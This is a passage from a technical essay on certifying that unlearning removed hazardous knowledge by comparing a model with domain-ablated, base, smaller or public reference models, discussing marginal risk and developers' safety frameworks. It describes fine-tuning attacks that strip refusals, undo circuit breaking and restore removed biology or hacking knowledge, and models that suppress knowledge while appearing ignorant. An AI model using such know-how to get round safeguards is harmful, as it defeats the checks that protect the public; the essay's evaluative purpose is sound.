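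*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) argues that deletion and privacy are separate goals and proposes a weaker definition. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, a simulator given what all the other parties saw must be able to reproduce the company's memory after the deletion. The company may therefore keep anything the person had already revealed to others. This seems too lenient for hazardous documents from the public web, because other people have already seen them.

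Chourasia and Shah's simulator, which holds every record except the deleted one, has to reproduce what the system outputs right after the deletion. They were concerned about deletion requests that depend on earlier outputs. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, someone reads Alice's message on a bulletin board, then asks the board to delete it, followed by Bob's message if Alice's mentioned Bob, or Charlie's if it didn't. Alice's message is gone either way, but whether Bob's or Charlie's is also missing reveals whether hers mentioned Bob. Filtering a training set could leave a similar trace. If a model knows about every common solvent except one, the gap suggests that the missing solvent matters.

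| Definition | What has to look the same | What the comparison may use |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The weights of the model | A model retrained without the record |
| Garg and colleagues | The company's memory and everything others saw | A world in which the person never sent the data |
| Godin and Lamontagne | The company's memory | Everything the other parties saw |
| Chourasia and Shah | The output after the deletion | All records except the deleted one |

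For a hazardous domain, Chourasia and Shah's choice fits best. Cohen and colleagues' privacy objection to it matters little here, because the retained documents in a language model's training set are usually not secret. The simulator can have all of them, but not the documents about the domain.

### Ways to build the reference

Vyas and colleagues need a model that had no access to a given copyrighted work, and they suggest several ways to get one. All of them can be adapted to exclude a whole domain instead of a single work, but some then lose their advantages.

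For copyright, retraining without the documents requires a separate model for every protected work, which is far too expensive. A developer worried about one hazardous domain needs only one extra model. If the candidate has to lack three domains, a single model trained without all three may be enough.

The developer can split the data into two halves and train one model on each. If each work appears in only one half, these two models provide a reference for every work in the dataset, because the model trained on the other half had no access to it. Vyas and colleagues demonstrated this with a set of small images, adding many copies of one picture to one half and many copies of a different picture to the other. Each model reproduced the picture from its own half but not the other one. They also describe an algorithm that combines two such models into one protected model.

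A hazardous domain is harder to split, because many documents contain the same facts and a random split would put some of those facts in both halves. The developer would have to put all the domain's documents in one half. A model trained on the other half would be an ordinary domain-ablated model, but with only half the training data. It would probably be worse at many unrelated tasks, which would make it harder to compare fairly with the candidate.

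The reference model can be trained on a small "golden dataset", by which Vyas and colleagues mean one that people have carefully checked for unlicensed material. Cohen uses the term for a dataset in which no more than one item stems from any copyrighted work. He thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and one large enough to pre-train a foundation model is "hopeless".

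Checking documents for hazardous content is simpler than tracing what each one copied, but there is still far too much text for people to read. A modest training set of 550 billion tokens (word fragments) contains roughly 400 billion words, which would take close to 14,000 years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. Developers therefore have to rely on automatic filters or accept a reference that has much less knowledge than the candidate on every subject.

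The reference can be trained only on data from before a cutoff date. Suppose the first paper on Q, the fictional toxin from the previous section, appeared in March 2019. A model trained only on older text cannot have learned from that paper or anything that copied it. This avoids tracing individual documents, but it only works for knowledge with a known and fairly recent origin. Dates on web pages are also unreliable, since page owners can edit them later. And the reference will lack everything else people wrote after March 2019, so it will differ from the candidate in many harmless ways.

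### Deciding which documents carry the domain

Every way of building the reference model, except using a cutoff date, depends on a list of documents to exclude. Vyas and colleagues warn that leaving out one copy of a work achieves little if near-duplicates stay in the data. They suggest grouping documents by content or by author and leaving out whole groups.

Cohen makes this an exact rule by using a graph in which an arrow runs from one work to another whenever the second stems from the first. To remove access to a work, the developer deletes it and every document that an arrow from it reaches. This would remove translations, parodies and long excerpts, even if they share few exact phrases with the original. Cohen acknowledges that whoever prepares the training data would have to work with the graph in practice.

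Suppose the training data contains the following documents:

- the original paper on Q
- a Spanish translation of the paper
- a forum post by someone who worked out the same method independently
- an industrial manual that describes the fourth step, because a paint manufacturer uses the same reaction
- a textbook chapter on the general class of reactions

Cohen's rule removes the paper and its translation. It keeps the forum post, because copyright allows people to arrive at the same result independently. But when the knowledge is hazardous, the post is as dangerous as the paper. The rule also keeps the manual and the textbook, and it is unclear whether it should. The manual contains useful knowledge about paint, but also one step of the method.

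The rule works for copyright because each work has an identifiable origin. A fact about chemistry may have many origins, or none that anyone can identify, so a graph of who copied whom will miss some of the relevant documents. The developer has to judge each document by what a reader could do with it, possibly in combination with other documents. This judgment gives no natural boundary, because a narrow filter leaves parts of the method in the reference model and a broad one also removes ordinary chemistry.

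If the reference model still knows parts of the method, the candidate can reveal those parts and pass. If the filter was too broad, the candidate may fail because it knows more ordinary chemistry than the reference, unless the judges of its outputs can distinguish that chemistry from the method. Filtering too broadly is the safer mistake for a security claim, but it gives a developer more false alarms to investigate.

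### Evidence from models trained on filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they tried to remove text related to biological threats from the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little. Their filter first checked the training documents against a list of blocked terms, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92 percent of the training documents passed. The stronger version of the filter deleted all the others, which made up 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. The weaker version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it sent the flagged documents to a trained classifier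 and deleted only those that the classifier also labeled unsafe, about 5 percent of the documents in that phase. The full two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. On the original test, a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also selected 1,076 questions from the original test, many of them among the 868, for a harder format in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

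The filtered models did no better than chance on the questions with separately rated answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

The difference was larger when the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier methods usually failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. These results support using a domain-ablated model as the reference when the adversary has the weights, because a model that has only learned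 to suppress its knowledge can resemble a domain-ablated model at first but stop resembling it after a little training on unrelated text.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good documents to be scarcer than computing power, since WMDP's creators reported spending more than 200,000 dollars on its datasets and tests. The result therefore depends on what the adversary already has. If the definition takes all fine-tuning documents from the auxiliary information z, an adversary who already has a large collection on the subject can teach that subject to the reference as well as to the candidate.

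One failed experiment raises doubts about the tests. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the biology documents to contain false information and added them to the training data, hoping to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further. The models' scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a score above chance does not prove that a reference model holds the facts, and testers should also use questions that models can't answer from such patterns.

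The experiments are limited to small models without chat training, which were trained only until the unfiltered one scored 50 percent on WMDP-Bio. The attacks give only a lower bound on what an adversary could extract. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on data filtered for toxic content were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can produce toxic text without any particular knowledge.

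O'Brien and colleagues published the weights of the filtered and unfiltered models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens. Anyone can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the reference. The training runs still differ slightly, because the filtered models were trained on some retained documents more than once to make up for the missing text.

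### What a match with this reference certifies

If a candidate matches a domain-ablated model, the excluded documents have left no trace in it that an adversary could use within the stated budget. The candidate may still have the capability, because the reference model could have acquired it in another way.

A reference model can still derive the excluded knowledge from documents that stayed in the data. Suppose the last step in making Q works at 52 °C, and the developer has removed every document that says so. One remaining paper reports that a certain ingredient breaks down above 55 °C. Another, on an unrelated product, explains that this type of reaction stops below 50 °C. A model that is good at chemistry can conclude that the temperature is between 50 and 55 °C, although neither paper mentions Q. If the reference gives this answer as often as the candidate, the candidate passes. The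 definition works correctly here, since the excluded documents added nothing, but both models still help someone make Q.

This problem probably grows as models improve. A small model may need a document that states the temperature, while a more capable one could work it out. Results from models with 6.9 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence of what a much larger model would infer from the same filtered data. A developer has to test the reference model directly, and repeat the test for each new generation of models.

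The user can also supply the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract. This does not count against the candidate, since the abstract is part of z.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool probably offers limited help in such cases, because people could use the search tool themselves. This is reasonable when a single abstract answers the question, but less convincing when the user would have to find 20 papers, notice that two disagree and work out which one is right. A domain-ablated model with a search tool might do all of this without having seen any of the papers in training.

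Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths from filtering. It made models fail even when the answer was in the prompt, which filtering could not do. A candidate model with circuit breaking could therefore reveal less than the domain-ablated reference, which a one-sided definition allows. However, every defense tested failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and put the passage in the prompt.

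A developer who wants to claim that a candidate model cannot help with Q therefore has to show that the candidate matches the reference, and that the reference fails at the relevant tasks even when testers give it the documents a realistic adversary would have. Retraining helps with the first, but the second requires an ordinary capability evaluation, which has all the weaknesses that led people to look for a definition by comparison.

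### Whether retraining is a well-defined target

Many developers cannot afford to retrain, so they try to get the same result by changing the finished model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) shows that a common group of methods cannot do this reliably. The paper calls a method local if it updates the model using only gradients from the forget set, the documents to be unlearned. These gradients indicate how each weight affects the model's error on those documents. The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the weights to increase that error.

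Developers train language models in stages, and two models trained on the same data in different orders can end up with different weights. This is a difficulty for a local method that does not take the order into account, because it applies the same rule to both models.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the forget set consists of one value, y, and the error is the square of the distance between the weight and y. With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient ascent increases the distance by 10 percent. If two models start with weights of 1.0 and 1.2, the gap between them also grows by 10 percent per step, from 0.2 to about 23 after 50 steps, so a retrained model cannot be close to both.

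Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. After enough steps, the difference between the two models' predictions grows at least exponentially. So for any fixed tolerance, at least one of the two models eventually ends up too far from the retrained one.

They then tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the same four datasets in four different orders and applied the same unlearning method to one of the datasets. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of the targeted responses by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but only by 2.9 if it had learned them last. Across the experiments, the effect on accuracy on a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

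The experiments are weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge than the theorem might suggest. The targeted responses were refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you", which are a behavior rather than factual knowledge. The researchers also compared the unlearned models with each other rather than with a retrained model, because they aimed only to show that the results diverge. The theorem itself does not cover methods that use the retained data, prepare for unlearning during training or come with a certificate.

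Yu and colleagues conclude that retraining is an ill-posed target for local methods. A retrained model is still a usable reference, since a developer who actually retrains meets the standard automatically. But Yu and colleagues' findings mean that "a model trained without these documents" can describe more than one model. A developer who moves the chemistry texts from the first training stage to the last may get a different reference from the same data. Random choices during training add variation too, which is why certified removal compares probability distributions over models instead of two particular models.

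The definition should therefore specify the whole recipe, including the order of the stages, and the reference run should follow it exactly, apart from the missing documents. Ideally, the developer would train several references with different random choices and check how much they differ. If two references disagree about Q as much as the candidate disagrees with either of them, the candidate's disagreement is not evidence that the removed documents had an effect. Most developers couldn't afford this for a large model, but they could estimate the variation by repeating only the later stages.

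### What retraining can expose

Matching a retrained model can also reveal data that nobody asked to delete. Cohen and colleagues show that this can happen with perfect retraining, in which the system behaves after each deletion exactly as if the deleted data had never existed.

The simplest example from Cohen and colleagues is a median, the middle value of a sorted list. Say five people report salaries of 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000 dollars, and a website publishes the median, 50,000. Alice, who earns 70,000, asks the website to delete her salary. Four values remain, and by their convention for an even number of values, the median is now the lower of the two middle values, 40,000. Alice has learned another person's exact salary, which she could not have learned without the deletion.

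Even the first exact median reveals somebody's salary, so it is arguably a bad choice for private data. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy. The dataset contains private records and some dummy entries that belong to the attacker. The number of dummy entries determines which batch of statistical questions about the private records the system has to answer. Each batch alone reveals little, but whenever the attacker deletes enough dummy entries, perfect retraining requires the system to answer the next batch. After all the batches, the attacker can reconstruct almost every private record. The attacker needs to control only a few entries, and their number can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

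This task is artificial, but the researchers also found leaks in a standard method that sorts data points into two clusters. Attackers could identify some points belonging to others by deleting their own points and watching the cluster centers move.

Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative in which a simulator receives the system's first output and the values of the deleted records. The simulator must then reproduce the whole series of outputs after the deletions. A published total passes because anyone can subtract the deleted values from the original total. The exact median fails because the original median and the deleted values do not determine the new median.

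This definition protects the people whose records remain, and it cannot replace the comparison with a domain-ablated model. Its simulator receives the original model, which in our case can explain Q, and the deleted documents, which are the papers on how to make Q. A developer could satisfy the definition by ignoring all deletion requests, since the output would then never change. Exposing retained records matters if the training data includes medical files or private messages, but it matters little for published chemistry. Outsiders also do not normally decide which hazardous documents a developer removes.

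The warning about publishing several versions does carry over. Cohen and colleagues describe a system whose outputs are each completely random but together reveal a deleted record. In a simplified version, the secret is a digit, 7. The system first publishes a random digit, say 5. After the deletion, it adds the secret to that digit, gets 12, and publishes the last digit, 2. Neither published digit reveals anything alone, but anyone who has both can work out that the sum was 12 and subtract 5 to get 7. A definition applied to each output separately, like Chourasia and Shah's, would not detect this leak.

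Developers of language models can create the same problem without any unusual algorithm. Suppose a company publishes two models, one trained without the documents on Q but with those on a second toxin, and the other trained with the documents on Q but without those on the second toxin. Even if each model matches its own domain-ablated reference perfectly, someone who downloads both can ask the second model about Q and the first about the other toxin. The adversary's view therefore has to include every version the developer has released, and the simulator should get only references that lack both domains.

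## Using a base, smaller or public model as the reference

Training a domain-ablated model means repeating an expensive training run, so developers often compare the candidate with something that already exists and that testers can query the same day. The usual choices are the base model the candidate was made from, a smaller model, or whatever the public can already use, such as a downloadable model or a search engine. None of these references was built to lack knowledge of the domain, so comparing the candidate with any of them supports a different claim than comparing it with a domain-ablated model.

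Copyright researchers have taken the same shortcut. *CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) describes an image generator that looks up pictures in a private collection as it generates. The paper notes that the reference for near access-freeness can simply be the public model the generator started from. Its guarantee limits how much an image can reveal about the private pictures beyond what the public model would produce.

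This works because the public model was never trained on the private collection. Golatkar and colleagues assume that the public model's training data is safe, and the guarantee does not cover anything the model memorized from that data. The assumption is much harder to defend for hazardous knowledge, because an existing general model has probably learned from many of the documents that contain it.

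### The base model

A base model has completed only the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. If the candidate is no better than its base model in the domain, this later training added nothing there.

That claim is useful to someone responsible only for the later training. Suppose a company downloads a public base model and trains it on its own chemistry reports to make an assistant. If the assistant is no better than the base model at helping people make the toxin Q, the company has not made Q easier to produce for anyone who could have used the base model.

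Comparing a model with its own earlier version can show what a stage of training contributed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company was about to publish. To find out how harmful an attacker could make the model, they trained it further on hacking and, separately, on biology. The model they started from had already been trained beyond the base stage, but the comparison works the same way as with a base model.

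The hacking tests were 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into software to find hidden text. The training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Scores on many biology tests rose substantially.

However, the biology scores rose both because the model became better at biology and because it stopped refusing. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the release version scored about zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts, who reached roughly 20 percent. A tester who took the zero as a measure of knowledge would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning taught the model everything it showed afterwards. To avoid this mistake, Wallace and colleagues also tested a version fine-tuned only to stop refusing.

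A base model can appear to lack information it has, because it continues a text instead of answering a question. If the prompt asks for the temperature of the last step in making Q, the model may write "Thanks in advance!", as if the question came from a forum post. The same model may produce the correct temperature, 52 °C, if the prompt is a laboratory report that stops just before the number.

Underestimating the base model can make a candidate fail unfairly, because information the base model already contained seems to be new in the candidate. It can also make a base model that contains dangerous information look like a safe reference. Suppose testers ask both models plain questions. The base model succeeds 1 percent of the time because it rarely answers properly, and the candidate succeeds 1 percent of the time because it usually refuses. The candidate passes, and the developer announces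 that neither model contains the information needed to make Q. An attacker then trains the candidate not to refuse and succeeds 9 percent of the time.

Testers therefore have to try as hard to extract knowledge from the reference as from the candidate. They can use several prompt formats, include worked examples about harmless substances, draw the same number of samples from each model, and fine-tune both on the same harmless questions and answers.

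Comparing a candidate with its base model doesn't help if the base model holds the hazardous knowledge, which is likely when the developer trained it on unfiltered web text. A candidate that retains all of that knowledge still passes, because it reveals no more than the base model does. For a developer who has applied an unlearning method, the base model is useful mainly for measuring how much knowledge the method removed. The comparison doesn't show how much remains.

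### A smaller model

Many developers train models in several sizes, so a smaller one is often available as a reference. If the smaller model can't do much harm, a candidate that does no better in the domain can't either. But a smaller model lacks general skill as well as knowledge, and when it fails, we can't tell which one was missing.

A candidate can therefore do better than the smaller model without having learned from any hazardous document. A capable model might work out the temperature for Q from the two harmless papers in the earlier example, while a smaller model trained on the same papers might not. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that models may rebuild a removed capability by recombining their remaining harmless knowledge. A candidate that fails the comparison with a smaller model may still be dangerous, but the failure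 does not prove that the developer left hazardous documents in the training data.

Wallace and colleagues' hacking experiment shows how much a model's results can depend on general skill. Their model often failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too soon on a promising approach. They gave it a web browser, but it did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up helpful information in only 4 percent. A smaller model with the same weaknesses could fail most of these challenges even if it knew a great deal about hacking.

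A small model may also have memorized the recipe. Instructions of a few hundred words fit easily in a model with billions of weights, and a model is more likely to memorize a text that appears many times in its training data. Even O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small unfiltered model had learned some of the biology that their filter removed. Suppose a small model can recite the method for Q but can't adapt it to a particular laboratory's equipment. Testers who only set practical tasks will conclude the model is harmless. If they later use it as the reference with a judge that looks for the written method, a candidate that recites the same text will pass.

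Giving the simulator more resources can partly separate skill from knowledge. If the small model knows each step but makes careless mistakes, more attempts will eventually produce a correct answer. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their hacking model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. They think a well-funded attacker could feasibly make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but that the number would deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

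In a capture-the-flag challenge, finding the hidden text confirms that an attempt succeeded, but answers to biology questions can't be checked this way. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores. Having the hacking model choose the best of several possible next steps produced only minor gains.

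Tools can also compensate for missing skill. For example, a program that balances chemical equations makes up for weak arithmetic without revealing anything about Q. But a web browser supplies knowledge, so testers should give it to both models or to neither.

Fine-tuning can teach the small model to plan and correct laboratory work, as long as the training documents concern harmless substances. But it may not close the gap. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to find errors that another model had inserted into existing biological protocols, and it was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

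Testers can use harmless tasks of similar difficulty to check whether fine-tuning and better tools have closed the skill gap between the small model and the candidate. Suppose the candidate completes 40 percent of these tasks, and the small model improves from 10 to 38 percent with this help. The candidate succeeds on Q 6 percent of the time. If the small model's success rate on Q has risen from 1 to 5 percent, the original gap on Q was mostly due to skill. If it is still 1 percent, the candidate probably has information about Q that the small model lacks.

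The testers can also give the small model the documents about Q and check whether it then succeeds. If it still fails, its earlier failures don't show whether it had the knowledge. This is only a diagnostic test, and the simulator must not receive these documents in the actual comparison. Even with these checks, some of the gap may remain hard to explain, because no tool or harmless training is certain to give a small model a large model's reasoning ability.

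### Public models and internet search

Comparing the candidate with a public model or a search engine can show that the candidate provides no uplift over what anyone can already get. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that studies of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks typically use internet search as the baseline. It adds that other available language models could be a better comparison for measuring the effect of releasing a particular model.

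Using a base, smaller or public model as the reference changes the meaning of the definition, because the reference no longer has to lack the knowledge. If a public model explains how to make Q, the candidate can explain it too and still pass. The developer can then truthfully claim that the candidate adds nothing to what is already available, but not that the candidate lacks the knowledge.

People who assess AI risks call the added danger "marginal risk". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, as opposed to absolute risk, which is the total.

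The argument for using marginal risk is based on what a decision would change. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make Q, removing the explanation from a second model protects hardly anyone, and may also remove useful chemistry. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model with public weights adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Williams and colleagues, who criticize some uses of the idea, agree that measuring risk against a baseline is generally sensible. It is also easier than measuring absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

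Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, also argues that if one developer paused to build better protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also usually prefers marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. But it says developers must state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a candidate that raises the success rate for making Q from 20 to 30 percent helps many more people succeed than one that doubles it from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

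The argument depends on conditions that may not hold. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three: attackers know about the riskier public model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing by using both models together. In cryptography, a simulator only has to exist, but here real attackers must be able and willing to use the public model instead. If a poisoner knows only about the candidate, releasing it can still do harm, even if an obscure public model gives the same answers.

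The definition can cover the combined use of models by giving the adversary both the candidate and the public model, and the simulator only the public model. If the public model can supply the ingredients of Q and the candidate can supply the procedure, the adversary can combine them but the simulator can't, so the candidate fails.

### A baseline that rises

If the reference is the best available public model, it becomes more capable as public models improve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI systems with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under the second baseline, each new model can look safe by comparison even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

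Suppose the best public model helps people make Q in 1 percent of attempts, and each new model may exceed the best one before it by one percentage point. After ten releases, the success rate can reach 11 percent even if every developer follows the rule. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, in which nobody notices the total because each step is small.

The baseline can also rise all at once, even if the rule allows no increase over it. If one careless developer publishes a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time, the rule immediately allows every other developer to do the same, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

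*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their earlier ones, and calls the practice a slippery slope. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The post uses the hypothetical example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic every month.

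Biologists do sometimes reason this way. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and AI developers mostly are not. Courts may not accept the reasoning. If someone worked at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease, each company could say its own failure made no difference, but some legal systems would still hold all five liable.

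The baseline can change quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If the same lag applies to knowledge of Q, a closed model that fails a comparison with the best open model today could pass about four months later without any change to its weights. The lag for a particular hazardous subject may be longer or shorter.

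Even with a rising baseline, it may be true of each release that the new model adds little to what the public already has. But showing this for every release does not limit how much the releases add in total, so a developer also needs a fixed reference.

One solution is to freeze the baseline at a certain date. A simulator with only the tools of 2021 does not get stronger when somebody publishes a new model. But this baseline becomes harder to test every year, because web pages change, companies withdraw old models, and test participants may have learned things from newer systems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline without language models and estimates it from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert feedback. This avoids recreating the past in an experiment, but the result depends on how well a few experts can judge probabilities.

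### What developers compare their models with

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use different baselines, which makes their claims hard to compare. The entries below for Anthropic and OpenAI come from their 2026 documents, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The others come from excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025.

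| Developer | Purpose of the comparison | Baseline | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lowest risk tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Public information or search engines | Yes |
| OpenAI | Second tier for the same threats | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Anthropic | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023, as an example | No |
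| Anthropic | Deciding whether to proceed when industry-wide risk is high | Risks that other AI systems pose anyway | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Setting the level of security | Public models with weaker security | Yes |
| Microsoft | Overall risk assessment | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon | Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Yes |

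Anthropic and OpenAI both use a fixed baseline to help determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a moving one that can then affect what the company does about it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy for severe risks, the company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. According to the clause as Williams and colleagues quote it, OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

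Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve a risk report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. Anthropic presents its current policy as a change from an earlier commitment to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did, but the May 2025 version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection.

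*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind a lower score for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. Williams and colleagues add that such comparisons are very hard to make accurately. A company has to establish what a competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, often from incomplete public information. It may also be unsure what its own model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

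OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss is an example of comparison with public models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It answered no to both questions.

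Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology with a web browser and specialist data, and compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was about as good as Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in protocols. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored on average about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. On most tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss without browsing.

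The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models. They acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do, which makes gpt-oss appear to add more than it does. This is the safer error for a claim that gpt-oss adds little. Putting less effort into gpt-oss than into its competitors would have made the results much less convincing.

OpenAI had specialists write down 52 laboratory protocols that nobody could find online, each with three questions about what had gone wrong. On this test, gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models, even before the biology training. Because internet search could not supply the protocols, the test comes closer than most to measuring help that people could not already get. But the questions are about general laboratory work, so a better score does not necessarily mean that the model knows more about weapons.

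Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss model with OpenAI's closed model o3. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper estimate of what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. The comparison shows that gpt-oss is generally less capable than o3, but not that the public could already get the same help, because the public version of o3 has safeguards. To support a claim about existing access, the simulator should get the public version and have to get past the safeguards itself.

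Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release adds only a small marginal risk, but they call their results noisy and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single release being a clear step up. They also think even small open models may reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace, so small reference models may not stay harmless in later generations.

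*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a comparison made when open weights are released cannot settle how much harm will follow, since others can fine-tune the model afterwards. Even if the comparison was accurate at release, an attacker two years later may have better training methods and documents than the adversary the testers imagined, and the developer can't withdraw the weights by then.

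### An invented case with three references and a domain-ablated model

The following numbers are invented. A developer applies an unlearning method to a model and tests the resulting candidate on a hazardous task. The candidate completes the task in 6 percent of attempts. The testers put equal effort into every model and make enough attempts that chance can't explain the differences in success rate. The candidate passes if its success rate is at most one percentage point above the reference's.

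| Reference | Success rate of the reference | Difference for the candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its base model | 8% | −2 points | Pass |
| A domain-ablated model | 3% | +3 points | Fail |
| A small public model | 1% | +5 points | Fail |

The candidate passes against its base model, which means that later training added no ability to complete the task. Unlearning may have removed some, but the candidate still succeeds three quarters as often as the base model, so the developer cannot claim that the knowledge is gone.

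The candidate fails the comparison with the domain-ablated model, so the hazardous documents probably still affect it. If those documents are the only relevant difference between the base and domain-ablated models, they account for five percentage points of the base model's 8 percent success rate. The candidate retains three of those five points, so unlearning removed only 40 percent of the documents' contribution. Even a candidate that matched the domain-ablated model would succeed 3 percent of the time, which may be too often for a sufficiently dangerous task.

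The candidate's failure in the comparison with the small public model means that it offers more help per attempt than people can get from that model. But hazardous documents can't account for the whole five-point difference, because the domain-ablated model was trained without them and still beats the small model by two points. Those two points probably reflect better reasoning or more knowledge of general chemistry.

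Allowing the simulator more attempts could reverse this last verdict. If attempts are independent and the simulator can recognize success, six attempts with the small model succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^6, or about 5.9 percent, so the candidate would pass. It would also pass against a new public model that succeeds in 7 percent of single attempts, although the candidate would be just as dangerous as before.

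## Setting how far the model may differ from the reference

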